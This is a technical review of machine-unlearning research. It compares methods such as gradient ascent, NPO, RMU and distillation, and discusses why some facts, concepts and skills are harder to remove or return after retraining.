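Suppression does not meet this condition, because the weights still hold the answer but the model no longer gives it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a very small network in which a useful signal survived just below the level at which an output unit responds. Restoring a single number partly exposed the signal. Large models may not suppress content in the same way.

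### How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs gradient descent in reverse on the forget set, so the model gives the text to be removed a lower and lower probability.

The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural place to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that each step keeps pushing about equally hard even after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. In language models, the outputs soon became gibberish. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

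$$L=-L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the method protects other content.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead weakens the push as an item's probability falls. It adapts a way of training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse one, which here is the text to be removed. If $r$ is the current probability of that text divided by its original probability, the loss for one item is

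$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+r^{\beta}\right).$$

NPO amounts to gradient ascent with each step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the model's current probability for the content being removed, divided by its original probability. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 for any $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Combined with training on the retain set, it gave reasonable results even when removing half the data, whereas earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth.

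Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations inside the network instead of on its outputs. For text in the forget set, it trains the model to move the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction $u$. For text in the retain set, it keeps them close to their original values:

$$L=\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}})-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}})-h_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2.$$

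Here $h$ stands for the activations, and $c$ sets how far to move them. Later layers can then no longer produce the answer from the values they receive.

An early version of the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) chose the direction by comparing activations for prompts that described the model as a novice and as an expert. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. On its biology questions, the method cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model from 65.5% to 29.3% (random guessing would score 25%). Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations. These did little better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the method had not merely masked the knowledge.

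That conclusion was too strong, because disrupting a model's activations can hide knowledge that remains in its weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later experiment with RMU in which a little further training raised accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%.

### Copying outputs into a new network

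Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher lacks the unwanted content, the student should learn to behave as if it also lacks that content. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether such behaviour is enough to show that the content has been removed. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a retrained reference on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

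When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one improved much faster than the reference. A student that had started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The two students had almost the same outputs, so the difference must have come from what remained in the formerly bilingual student's weights. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

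One proposed method first suppresses the content with an ordinary unlearning method and then distils the suppressed model into a new network. The new network copies the suppressed model's behaviour but doesn't acquire most of the content that was only hidden. Distilling into a new network takes a lot of compute, so a variant shrinks the suppressed model's weights, adds random noise, and then repairs the damage by distillation. More damage made the removal more durable but took more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, the removed content returned as slowly as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80% as much compute as that retraining.

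### Three senses of "hard to remove"

Lee and colleagues' bilingual model lost Korean easily if the test is its output, and hardly at all if the test is how fast it relearns. "Hard to remove" can mean any of the following:

| Sense | Typical measurement |
|---|---|
| Removal needs a large change | Number of training steps, or how many weights change and by how much, before the model stops producing the content |
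| Removal damages other content | Accuracy lost on the retain set for a given amount of forgetting |
| The content returns easily | Accuracy on the removed content after further training, or the amount of training needed to restore it |

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how much models that accept both images and text must change to forget different content. They paired real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones they had added by fine-tuning. With the same NPO settings, accuracy on the invented content collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while accuracy on the real content fell much more slowly. The real people and landmarks had probably appeared in many more images and texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning something in pretraining.

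Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically that removing pretrained content does more damage than removing fine-tuned content. A developer can remove fine-tuned content without damage by going back to the model from before fine-tuning. No such copy exists for pretrained content, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, removing it must cause some loss of other knowledge. The argument concerns the best possible outcome, so an unlearning method applied to fine-tuned content may still do damage that going back to the earlier model would avoid.

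Their measurements on one of these models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, show why a single score is not enough. Gradient difference cut accuracy on new pictures of the removed concepts from 74.9% to 4.3%, but it also cut accuracy on pictures of retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%. RMU cut accuracy on pictures of the removed concepts almost as far, to 4.5%, and accuracy on pictures of the retained ones only to 65.7%. However, RMU had largely removed the ability to answer from a picture and little else about the concepts. When questions described the removed concepts in text instead of showing them, the model's accuracy was still 74.1%, compared with 79.9% before removal.

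Those figures come from pictures that the unlearning methods had not used. Chew and colleagues found that testing on the pictures used for unlearning can make forgetting look more complete than it is, which matters for concept removal. Results also depend on tuning. RMU clearly beat a rival method at one step size but lost to it at a step size five times larger. How hard some content seems to remove therefore depends partly on the method and its settings.

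### Deeb and Roger's relearning test

Deeb and Roger test whether an unlearning method removes facts or only suppresses them, using a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another. They apply the method to all of the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. If the method removed the facts from the weights, retraining should not improve the model's accuracy on the held-out fifth. If it only made the model less likely to give the answers, retraining should reverse that effect, and the model should be able to answer questions about the held-out facts again.

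They used four datasets, each divided into five parts of 157 questions:

- years of major events in the 20th century;
- MMLU questions, grouped so that each part covered different subjects;
- questions from the WMDP benchmark, without those that tested skills or overlapped with others;
- randomly generated names with random years of birth, which they taught the model by fine-tuning.

The first three consist of things that the model, Llama 3 8B, had learned in pretraining. The unlearning methods received the facts as plain sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so that success did not depend on one wording. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained content. They measured the recovery rate,

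$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

on the facts left out of the retraining. For the pretrained facts, it was at least 88% for every method. Nor was the need to protect other content what kept the methods from removing the facts. When the researchers applied RMU to the event years so strongly that accuracy on retained content fell to 25%, most of the facts still came back.

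Random guessing alone gives a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four possible answers, guessing scores about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. In the same test, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%.

### The birthday correction

In the first version of their study, Deeb and Roger recovered the birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. They replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment. The recovery rate was now below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, which is not far from guessing, but it was still high for RMU. The results for the pretrained facts did not change.

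Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They conclude that testing an unlearning method on fine-tuned facts can make it look more effective than it would be on facts learned in pretraining. TOFU and many other benchmarks use invented facts taught by fine-tuning.

The birthdays are also random, unlike the other facts, and no other training text mentions the invented people. That may have made the birthdays easier to remove, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the exact year of an event is also hard to infer from anything else, and the event years came back. The study used only one fine-tuned dataset, so its results don't show which difference mattered or which facts are generally hardest to remove.

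Another experiment showed that the test can detect birthdays that are hidden but still in the model. Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied gradient difference only to the second half. The first half could not change during unlearning, so the information had to still be there. Accuracy on the birthdays in the forget set fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

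### Does recovery prove that the information was still there?

Feng and colleagues object that retraining can teach a model new information. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly, although it could not have learned anything about them. The training questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess. In a relearning test, such an improvement would look like the return of suppressed knowledge.

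Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. After retraining, the unlearned models recovered most of their accuracy on WMDP biology questions when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but much less when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially after NPO. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in handling multiple-choice questions.

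Deeb and Roger designed their test to meet the first objection. They chose facts that share little information and checked the birthdays with a model that had never seen them. After training on four-fifths of the birthdays, that model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, only slightly above chance. They could not check the event years this way because the model had already seen them in pretraining, so the argument there depends on how hard it is to guess one event's year from another's. Hints and practice with the format might explain a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain a return to 88% of the original accuracy across three different kinds of fact.

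In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) give another explanation for why removed facts return. They argue that the facts stay in the weights, and that unlearning mostly damages representations that many facts share, such as the idea of a capital, rather than just making the model unwilling to answer. For example, an update meant to remove "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly by their measure. Retraining on other facts repairs the shared representations, so the removed facts work again.

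In 50 runs, Sondej and Yang recorded the accuracy on removed facts when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining could reverse the removal achieved after that point, but not the removal achieved before it. The removal that damaged other content was therefore also the removal that failed to last, which links two senses of difficulty. Their own method filters out the shared representations before computing each update. After retraining, the remaining reduction in accuracy was more than 30 times that of the best rival method.

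Facts learned in fine-tuning can also return after removal. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, removed ten of TOFU's invented authors from a model, then retrained it on questions about other authors' full names. The removed names reappeared, and an answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, which would be very hard to guess. Retraining on different questions about the removed authors restored the names less well, and in one setting not at all, so similar wording mattered more than a shared subject.

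This seems to conflict with the birthday result, where the retraining questions also had the same form as the test questions. One possible reason is that Yoon and colleagues used question-and-answer text for both removal and retraining, while Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to remove the birthdays. Feng and colleagues found that retraining generally needs fewer examples to restore content when the removal and retraining text have the same format.

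A failed attempt to recover content is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts would not expose the others. Still, some newer methods withstand much more retraining than the ones Deeb and Roger tested. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method that removed five topics. After retraining on two of them, accuracy on the other three was 5%, and it reached only 15% after five times as much retraining.

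Deeb and Roger's test also does not suit most skills. It needs items that share almost no information, but learning to solve one programming exercise, for example, helps a model solve others. Researchers can instead compare how fast an unlearned model learns the skill with how fast a reference model trained from scratch without it does, as Lee and colleagues did with multiplication. Training such a reference is practical for small models but rarely for large ones.

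## Which facts are hardest to remove?

The same unlearning method can remove one item and barely affect another. In image classifiers, the items with the highest memorisation scores are usually the hardest to remove. In language models, the hardest facts to remove often seem to be common ones such as "Paris is the capital of France", even though each document that states such a fact has a memorisation score near zero. Both results can be right because the experiments set different targets for removal.

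### Memorised images

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, ranked the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by memorisation score. For each dataset they made three forget sets of 3,000 images: those with the lowest scores, those with scores nearest 0.5 and those with the highest. They applied eight unlearning methods to each set and compared the results with a retrained reference. Their combined score multiplies three kinds of agreement:

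$$(1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})\times(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})\times(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the reference, on the forget set, the retain set or new images. A perfect match scores 1.

If a developer does nothing, the model's score depends on how memorised the images are. On the most memorised CIFAR-10 images, the original model is 100% accurate and the reference is 23.4% accurate. The two models are equally accurate on the retain set and differ by 1.4 percentage points on new images, so doing nothing scores 0.234 × 1 × 0.986 = 0.23. On the least memorised images, the reference is 99.7% accurate without having trained on any of them, so the original model already behaves like the reference and doing nothing scores 0.99.

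| Method | CIFAR-10, least memorised | CIFAR-10, most memorised | CIFAR-100, least memorised | CIFAR-100, most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The result for doing nothing follows almost directly from the definition of the memorisation score.

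SalUn, which trains selected weights to give wrong labels, followed the usual order on CIFAR-100 but reversed it on CIFAR-10. There it cut accuracy on the least memorised images to 81.3%, below the reference's 99.7%, so it removed too much.

"Harder" here means that a method ends up further from the retrained reference. If the aim were to make the classifier fail on the forget set, the memorised images would be easier to remove. Further training on the retain set cut accuracy on the most memorised CIFAR-100 images from 99.9% to 12.3%, but left it at 99.9% on the least memorised ones.

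Zhao and colleagues used these differences to choose a method for each kind of image. For a mixed CIFAR-10 forget set, they left the least memorised third alone, used further training for the middle third and then applied SalUn to the most memorised third. The combined score was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the best single method applied to the whole set at once.

### Entangled images

They also tested entanglement, measured from the values in the network's second-to-last layer. It is high when the images within the forget and retain sets are widely spread but the sets' centres are close together. On CIFAR-10, raising entanglement lowered the score for gradient difference from 0.94 to 0.80, and for training on random labels from 0.77 to 0.44. A likely reason is that forcing a wrong label on one image also changes the labels the network gives to retained images that it represents in nearly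 the same way.

However, the comparison does not isolate entanglement, because the average memorisation score also rose, from 0.08 in the least entangled CIFAR-10 set to 0.39 in the most entangled one. Leaving the model unchanged also scored worse on the most entangled set, 0.76 instead of 0.94, although this could not have disturbed the retained images. Some of the apparent effect of entanglement must therefore come from a greater distance to the reference. Entanglement cannot explain the effect of memorisation in the same way, because the most memorised forget sets in the memorisation experiment were less entangled than the other two.

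### Facts that occur often

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts that appear more often in training are harder to remove from language models. They trained models with 20 million to 210 million weights on biographies of 10,000 invented people, and showed some people's biographies ten times as often as others', in varied wording. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on new questions about either group, so the two groups were at a similar level before removal.

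The researchers then tried to remove facts such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers. Gradient ascent lowered the smallest model's score on these questions to below 20% for both groups. But when the prompt was the start of a biography, the model completed the employer's name about 20 percentage points more accurately for people who appeared more often than for the others, a difference that the question scores didn't show.

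Larger models lost the ability to answer questions but kept more of their ability to complete biographies. Training a model to reply "I don't know" affected the facts even less. Accuracy in completing biographies stayed at 98% or more for both groups, which clearly shows that the training suppressed the facts.

Krishnan and colleagues also tried to remove real facts from OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other, which was about 18.4 million times for "France" and "Paris" and about 44,000 times for "Aruba" and "Oranjestad". When the loss of other abilities was similar, the methods removed frequent facts less completely than rare ones. In some cases the model stopped giving the answer to a frequent fact but still scored 99% or above when asked whether the correct answer was true or false.

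The biographies are better evidence that frequency is the cause, because the researchers controlled how often each one appeared. Real facts differ in ways other than frequency, and the counts of how often they appear are rough. *Othello* was classed among the rarely mentioned books because the search used its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times.

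### Two benchmarks of popular and rare facts

Two benchmarks grade real facts by popularity. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUET, which has 28,600 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measures popularity by Wikipedia link counts. *The Silence of the Facts*, by the same team (2026), describes UNLamb, which has 11,600 questions and uses monthly Wikipedia page views. Both papers conclude that popular facts are harder to remove, but their measurements do not consistently show this.

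The table shows results for negative preference optimisation (NPO). Scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with the right ones, from 0 to 1, before and after removal. "Fine-tuned" models had extra training on the benchmark's facts first.

| Benchmark and model | Rare facts | Popular facts | Retained facts when removing rare ones | Retained facts when removing popular ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
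| DUET, Llama 8B as released | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.87 → 0.89 |
| DUET, Llama 8B fine-tuned | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.94 → 0.36 | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.85 |
| DUET, Gemma 7B as released | 0.52 → 0.47 | 0.70 → 0.43 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.45 → 0.53 |
| DUET, Gemma 7B fine-tuned | 0.97 → 0.30 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| UNLamb, Llama 8B fine-tuned | 0.97 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.83 |
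| UNLamb, Gemma 7B fine-tuned | 0.46 → 0.32 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.51 |

Rare facts fell further in three of the six rows and popular facts in two, while in the fine-tuned Llama on DUET the two fell about equally. Which kind falls further also depends on the method. For that model, gradient difference left an overlap of 0.76 for rare facts and 0.22 for popular ones. UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy an adjusted version of its own outputs, left 0.65 for rare facts and 0.87 for popular ones.

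The rise from 0.77 to 0.92 in the first row is probably misleading, because accuracy on the popular facts fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when another language model judged whether the answers were correct. The answers may have moved closer to the reference wording while their content got worse. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest instead that the model treated the attempted removal as more training on familiar facts.

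The evidence that popular facts are harder to remove is stronger when measured by damage to other facts, at least in Llama. In the fine-tuned Llama on DUET, NPO reduced the overlap for rare and popular facts by almost the same amount, but removing the popular facts lowered the score on retained facts by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the rare ones. In UNLamb, gradient ascent lowered Llama's score on popular facts from 1.00 to 0.19, but it also lowered the score on retained facts from 0.99 to 0.41. One damaged model gave the capital of France as "LaBaguette".

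In the fine-tuned Gemma, settings that removed many rare facts left most popular ones in place. Stronger removal was possible but damaged other content. On DUET, gradient ascent reduced the overlap for popular facts to zero, but it also reduced the overlap for retained facts from 0.92 to 0.32. Popular facts can therefore be hard to remove because they resist a given method or because removing them damages other content, depending on the model and settings.

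UNLamb's results also contradict its proposed general rule that popular facts need more aggressive settings. At the smallest step size reported for the largest forget sets, gradient ascent cut Llama 8B's score on popular facts from 1.00 to 0.50, but its score on rare facts only from 0.97 to 0.94.

### Facts learned in pretraining or fine-tuning

Some of the difference between rare and popular facts in UNLamb may come from when the model learned them. Before fine-tuning, Llama 8B scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of the facts and 0.05 on the rarest 15%. It must have learned most of the rare facts during fine-tuning, whereas it had already learned many of the popular ones in pretraining. Deeb and Roger's corrected birthday experiment suggests that facts taught only by fine-tuning can be easier to remove, so the rare facts may have been easier to remove partly for this reason, not just because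 they were rare.

DUET largely avoids this problem for Llama because it includes only facts that the released Llama 8B could already recall. It also lets researchers compare the same facts with and without extra fine-tuning. Borisiuk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the facts first made removal smoother and preserved 10 to 50% more of the content meant to be kept, at the same step size.

The fine-tuned model had learned the facts in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so this doesn't compare pretraining with fine-tuning alone. The overlap for popular facts in the fine-tuned Llama ended at 0.36, well below the released model's 0.77, so NPO did more than undo the fine-tuning. Without a relearning test, these scores cannot show whether NPO removed the facts or suppressed them.

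How easily fine-tuned facts could be removed also depended on which weights the fine-tuning changed. The results above come from fine-tuning through adapters, the small sets of added weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead and then applied NPO at the same step size, the overlap for popular facts stayed at 1.00. Doubling NPO's step size cut the overlap to 0.21.

### Do the image and language results conflict?

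A frequent fact and a single document that states it have very different effects on a model. Let $G$ be the group of all training documents that state the fact. A version of the memorisation score for the whole group is

$$\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f\text{ gives the fact}]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus G)}[f\text{ gives the fact}].$$

Suppose 1,000 documents give a country's capital, and a model trained on all of them answers correctly 99% of the time. Leaving out one document might make no difference, so that document's score is 0 and untraining it requires no change. Leaving out all 1,000 might lower accuracy to 1%, so the group's score is 0.98 and removing the fact requires a large change. If a birthday occurs in only one document, the document's score and the group's score are the same.

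Zhao and colleagues studied untraining, where a model could match the retrained reference perfectly and still label a common kind of image correctly. In the language-model studies, the goal was to remove the fact itself, so a correct answer counted as a failure. Other items that support the same answer can therefore make an item trivial to untrain while keeping the answer in the model.

The experiments support each half of this explanation separately, but none measured the memorisation scores of a fact's individual sources and then tried to remove that fact from the same model. The closest evidence comes from Meeus and colleagues, who found that near-copies lowered an answer's memorisation score even though models reproduced the answer more closely.

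The number of sources also doesn't explain how the fact survives, because an unlearning method usually changes the model's response to a few questions rather than undoing the sources one by one. Repeated exposure in varied wording might give the model more ways to retrieve the fact, some of which survive. Or it might strengthen a single stored association, so that removing it takes a larger change. The biographies are consistent with both explanations, since the frequent ones had more exposures and more wordings. The curvature edit damaged rare relations most, which is also consistent with frequent facts being more resilient, although the edit did not target particular facts.

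### Random strings and ordinary sentences

How closely an item resembles the rest of the training data also affects how hard it is to remove. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) studied a 220-million-weight model that translates between English and German. They added random ten-character strings to its training data, which are out-of-distribution because they look nothing like the other data, and ordinary sentence pairs, which are in-distribution. Each item appeared 1, 10 or 100 times, with a separate set of 512 items for each number of repetitions.

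They then ran gradient ascent on one set at a time. After one pass of 16 steps, the random strings were still clearly more probable than new random strings, and translation quality had hardly fallen. Signs of training on the ordinary sentences disappeared much faster, and translation quality also fell quickly. The contrast held at each number of repetitions.

Random strings were therefore harder to remove in that they took more steps, but easier in that removing them did less damage to other content. A leaked password is probably more like a random string than an ordinary sentence, although this experiment did not include passwords.

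When Baluta and colleagues removed the sentences that had appeared 100 times, similar sentences that had appeared once, which were not in the forget set, also lost much of the effect of training. Similar sentences from outside the training data were almost unaffected. Entanglement is a plausible explanation for the effect on the other trained sentences, but it doesn't explain why similarity mattered so much less for the untrained ones.

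Gradient ascent also overshot. After a full pass, the model's predictions for the ordinary sentences did not resemble those of a model that had never trained on them. Stopping earlier made the two models' predictions more similar. The method did not train on the retain set, and doing so might have limited the damage. The ordinary sentences were therefore lost quickly partly because of this simple method and partly because of the sentences themselves.

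### Predicting difficulty from circuits

Frequency cannot be the only source of difficulty, because some invented facts are harder to remove than others, even though none has a history on the web. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict these differences from the original model. Their measure uses each item's circuit, here meaning the connections between the model's components that matter most for its answer to that item.

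They first ran trial removals on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, to find items that were consistently easy or hard to remove. They extracted one reference circuit for the easy items and one for the hard items. For any other item, they calculate how similar its circuit is to each reference, $s_{\text{easy}}$ and $s_{\text{hard}}$, and combine the two:

$$\text{difficulty}=\frac{1-s_{\text{easy}}}{(1-s_{\text{easy}})+(1-s_{\text{hard}})}.$$

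If an item's circuit has a similarity of 0.8 to the easy reference and 0.4 to the hard one, its difficulty score is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. A score near 1 predicts that the item will be hard to remove.

To test the measure, Cheng and colleagues replaced TOFU's usual forget set with sets they predicted would be easy or hard to remove. They scored removal from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers that overlapped less with the original ones. The average score across four unlearning methods was 57.8 for the usual set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard set. Removing the hard set also did slightly more damage to retained content. An item's length had almost no relation to its predicted difficulty.

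The easy items relied more on a few frequently used connections, mainly in the early and middle layers. The hard items used a wider mix of connections, with more in late layers or leading directly to the output. A method may need to change more of the network to remove an answer that depends on many connections. But the researchers did not alter these connections to test whether hard items became easier to remove, so the differences may accompany difficulty without causing it.

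The prediction also depends on trial removals, although a new item can be scored without removing it first. When Cheng and colleagues based the reference circuits on a different unlearning method, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.76, so the choice of method made some difference.

Another measure treats an item as hard to remove if small random changes to the weights barely alter the item's probability. Two good measures of difficulty should be positively correlated, but on TOFU the correlation between this one and the circuit measure was −0.27. Items that ranked as harder on one measure were, if anything, slightly easier on the other.

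## Are facts harder to remove than concepts and skills?

The experiments on rare and common facts compare facts only with other facts, so they don't show whether facts in general are harder to remove than concepts or skills. A skill might be easier to remove because it runs through a circuit that researchers can find and edit. Or it might be harder, because the network learned it from many examples, uses parts of it for other tasks and can rebuild it from what is left. Few experiments compare facts directly with concepts or skills, and in those that do, the content also differs in other ways.

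### Arbitrary facts resist interpretation

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) suggested that methods for removing facts might also remove skills, because skills depend on facts. For example, a model can't write Python without knowing Python's syntax. A reader replied that facts and skills might behave differently. Researchers have found the circuits for a few skills and edited them directly, but they haven't managed to do this for large collections of arbitrary facts.

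The reader's evidence was *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), which studied how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The researchers narrowed the process down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 units, which could reliably turn an athlete's name into the right sport, but they could not fully explain how those layers did it.

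In a later post from the project, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that a network's recall of purely arbitrary facts can't be explained in the usual way, as a series of meaningful steps. A network that classifies photos can use features that many photos share, such as edges, but arbitrary facts have no useful features in common. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help to work out Donovan Mitchell's team. A unit in the network might therefore output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other arbitrary values for other athletes. The network finds the right sport by adding up the outputs of many such units, and no intermediate step means anything by itself. By contrast, the steps in the modular-addition network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed correspond to angles and sums of angles.

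If a network stores facts like this, deleting units to remove one fact would damage others. Deleting the unit in the example would affect what the network recalls about both LeBron James and Aaron Judge.

But content can be removed without an explanation of how the network stores or computes it. Hase and colleagues changed a model's answers by editing layers where tracing had not found the facts, and most unlearning methods use gradient descent to determine which weights change. The argument also depends on comparing difficult facts with an unusually simple skill. We can't learn much about how a large model writes Python from a network that only does modular addition.

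Many facts are not purely arbitrary either. The Google DeepMind team describes a middle category, "memorisation with rules of thumb". For example, most English nouns form their plural with an "s", but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Even the athletes' sports followed weak patterns, since the last part of a name was enough to guess the sport better than chance.

### Skills and concepts can be rebuilt

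Roger writes that removing information can't stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose. For example, the knowledge that helps students with security exercises also helps criminals attack computers. Removal also can't stop a model from rediscovering the content by reasoning, or learning it again from the prompt. No model can work out a stranger's birthday, but a capable one might work out how to write a recursive function (one that calls itself). In 2024, Roger thought that models could not do this from scratch, but expected them to be able to rediscover more over time.

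Another reader wondered whether a relearning test would be too strict for a method that perfectly removed everything about Harry Potter from a model. The removal might leave a gap that exactly fit the missing content, so that a little retraining would restore the whole subject. The reply was that this removal would offer little protection, because someone misusing the model might be able to recover the content from the gap.

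A third reader thought that Deeb and Roger's random birthdays were easy to remove because a model has to store each one separately. The event years are evidence against this explanation. They also seem largely unconnected to one another, but they were recovered about as fully as the other pretrained facts.

### Specific facts and common sense

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tested the removal of specific facts and common sense. The facts came from Wikidata and included capitals, film directors and company headquarters. The common-sense relations came from ConceptNet, a database of statements about what things are, what they are for and where people find them. The unlearning methods trained only on direct questions, but the tests also included reworded questions, reversed questions and questions that needed several steps.

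The table shows removal scores for the specific facts. A score of 0 means the model's answers fully match the correct ones, and 1 means the two don't overlap at all.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, direct questions | Llama 3 8B, reversed questions | Mistral 7B, direct questions | Mistral 7B, reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
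| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, combines NPO with training on related facts that the model should keep. In Mistral, gradient ascent stopped nearly all correct answers to direct questions but not to reversed ones. A model can therefore have several routes to a single fact, and blocking one may not block the others.

Dahal and colleagues tested common-sense relations only on Llama. Gradient ascent and NPO had limited effect, and the researchers conclude that common sense is significantly harder to remove than specific facts. They suggest that the model's weights hold it more deeply. AlphaEdit and WISE, two methods designed for editing facts, seemed to work better on common sense than the gradient-based methods, although both had done worse than NPO on Llama's specific facts.

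This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, but the two kinds of content also differed in other ways. The benchmark's Wikidata entries are all fairly well known, but the use of a knife probably comes up in far more texts, and in more varied wording, than the director of a film. Frequency alone could therefore explain the result. The scoring may also be unreliable, because a common-sense question often has several right answers. A model may seem to have forgotten something when it has only switched to another right answer, or seem to remember it because it happened to use a common word.

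Each common-sense relation is also a single association rather than everything that a model knows about a subject. The result supports the claim that common associations are harder to remove than specific ones more strongly than it supports the claim that concepts are harder to remove than facts.

Even NEDS, which scored 1.00 on direct questions in Llama, lowered the model's average probability for those answers only from 0.94 to 0.79. The average probability for retained facts fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

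### Knowledge and toxic language

Different kinds of content may call for different removal methods, which makes it hard to compare how difficult they are to remove. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to remove hazardous knowledge and toxic language from four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For the knowledge, they used a version of RMU that targets the direction of the model's activations, not their size. The same approach reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3%.

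They then designed a separate method for toxicity. At several layers, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, which gave them a "toxic direction" for each layer. These directions differed so much between layers that no single one could represent toxicity throughout the network. They trained the model to keep its activations for toxic text at right angles to the toxic direction at nine layers across the early, middle and late parts of the network. This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24%. Changing only one or two layers in Llama left toxicity near its original level.

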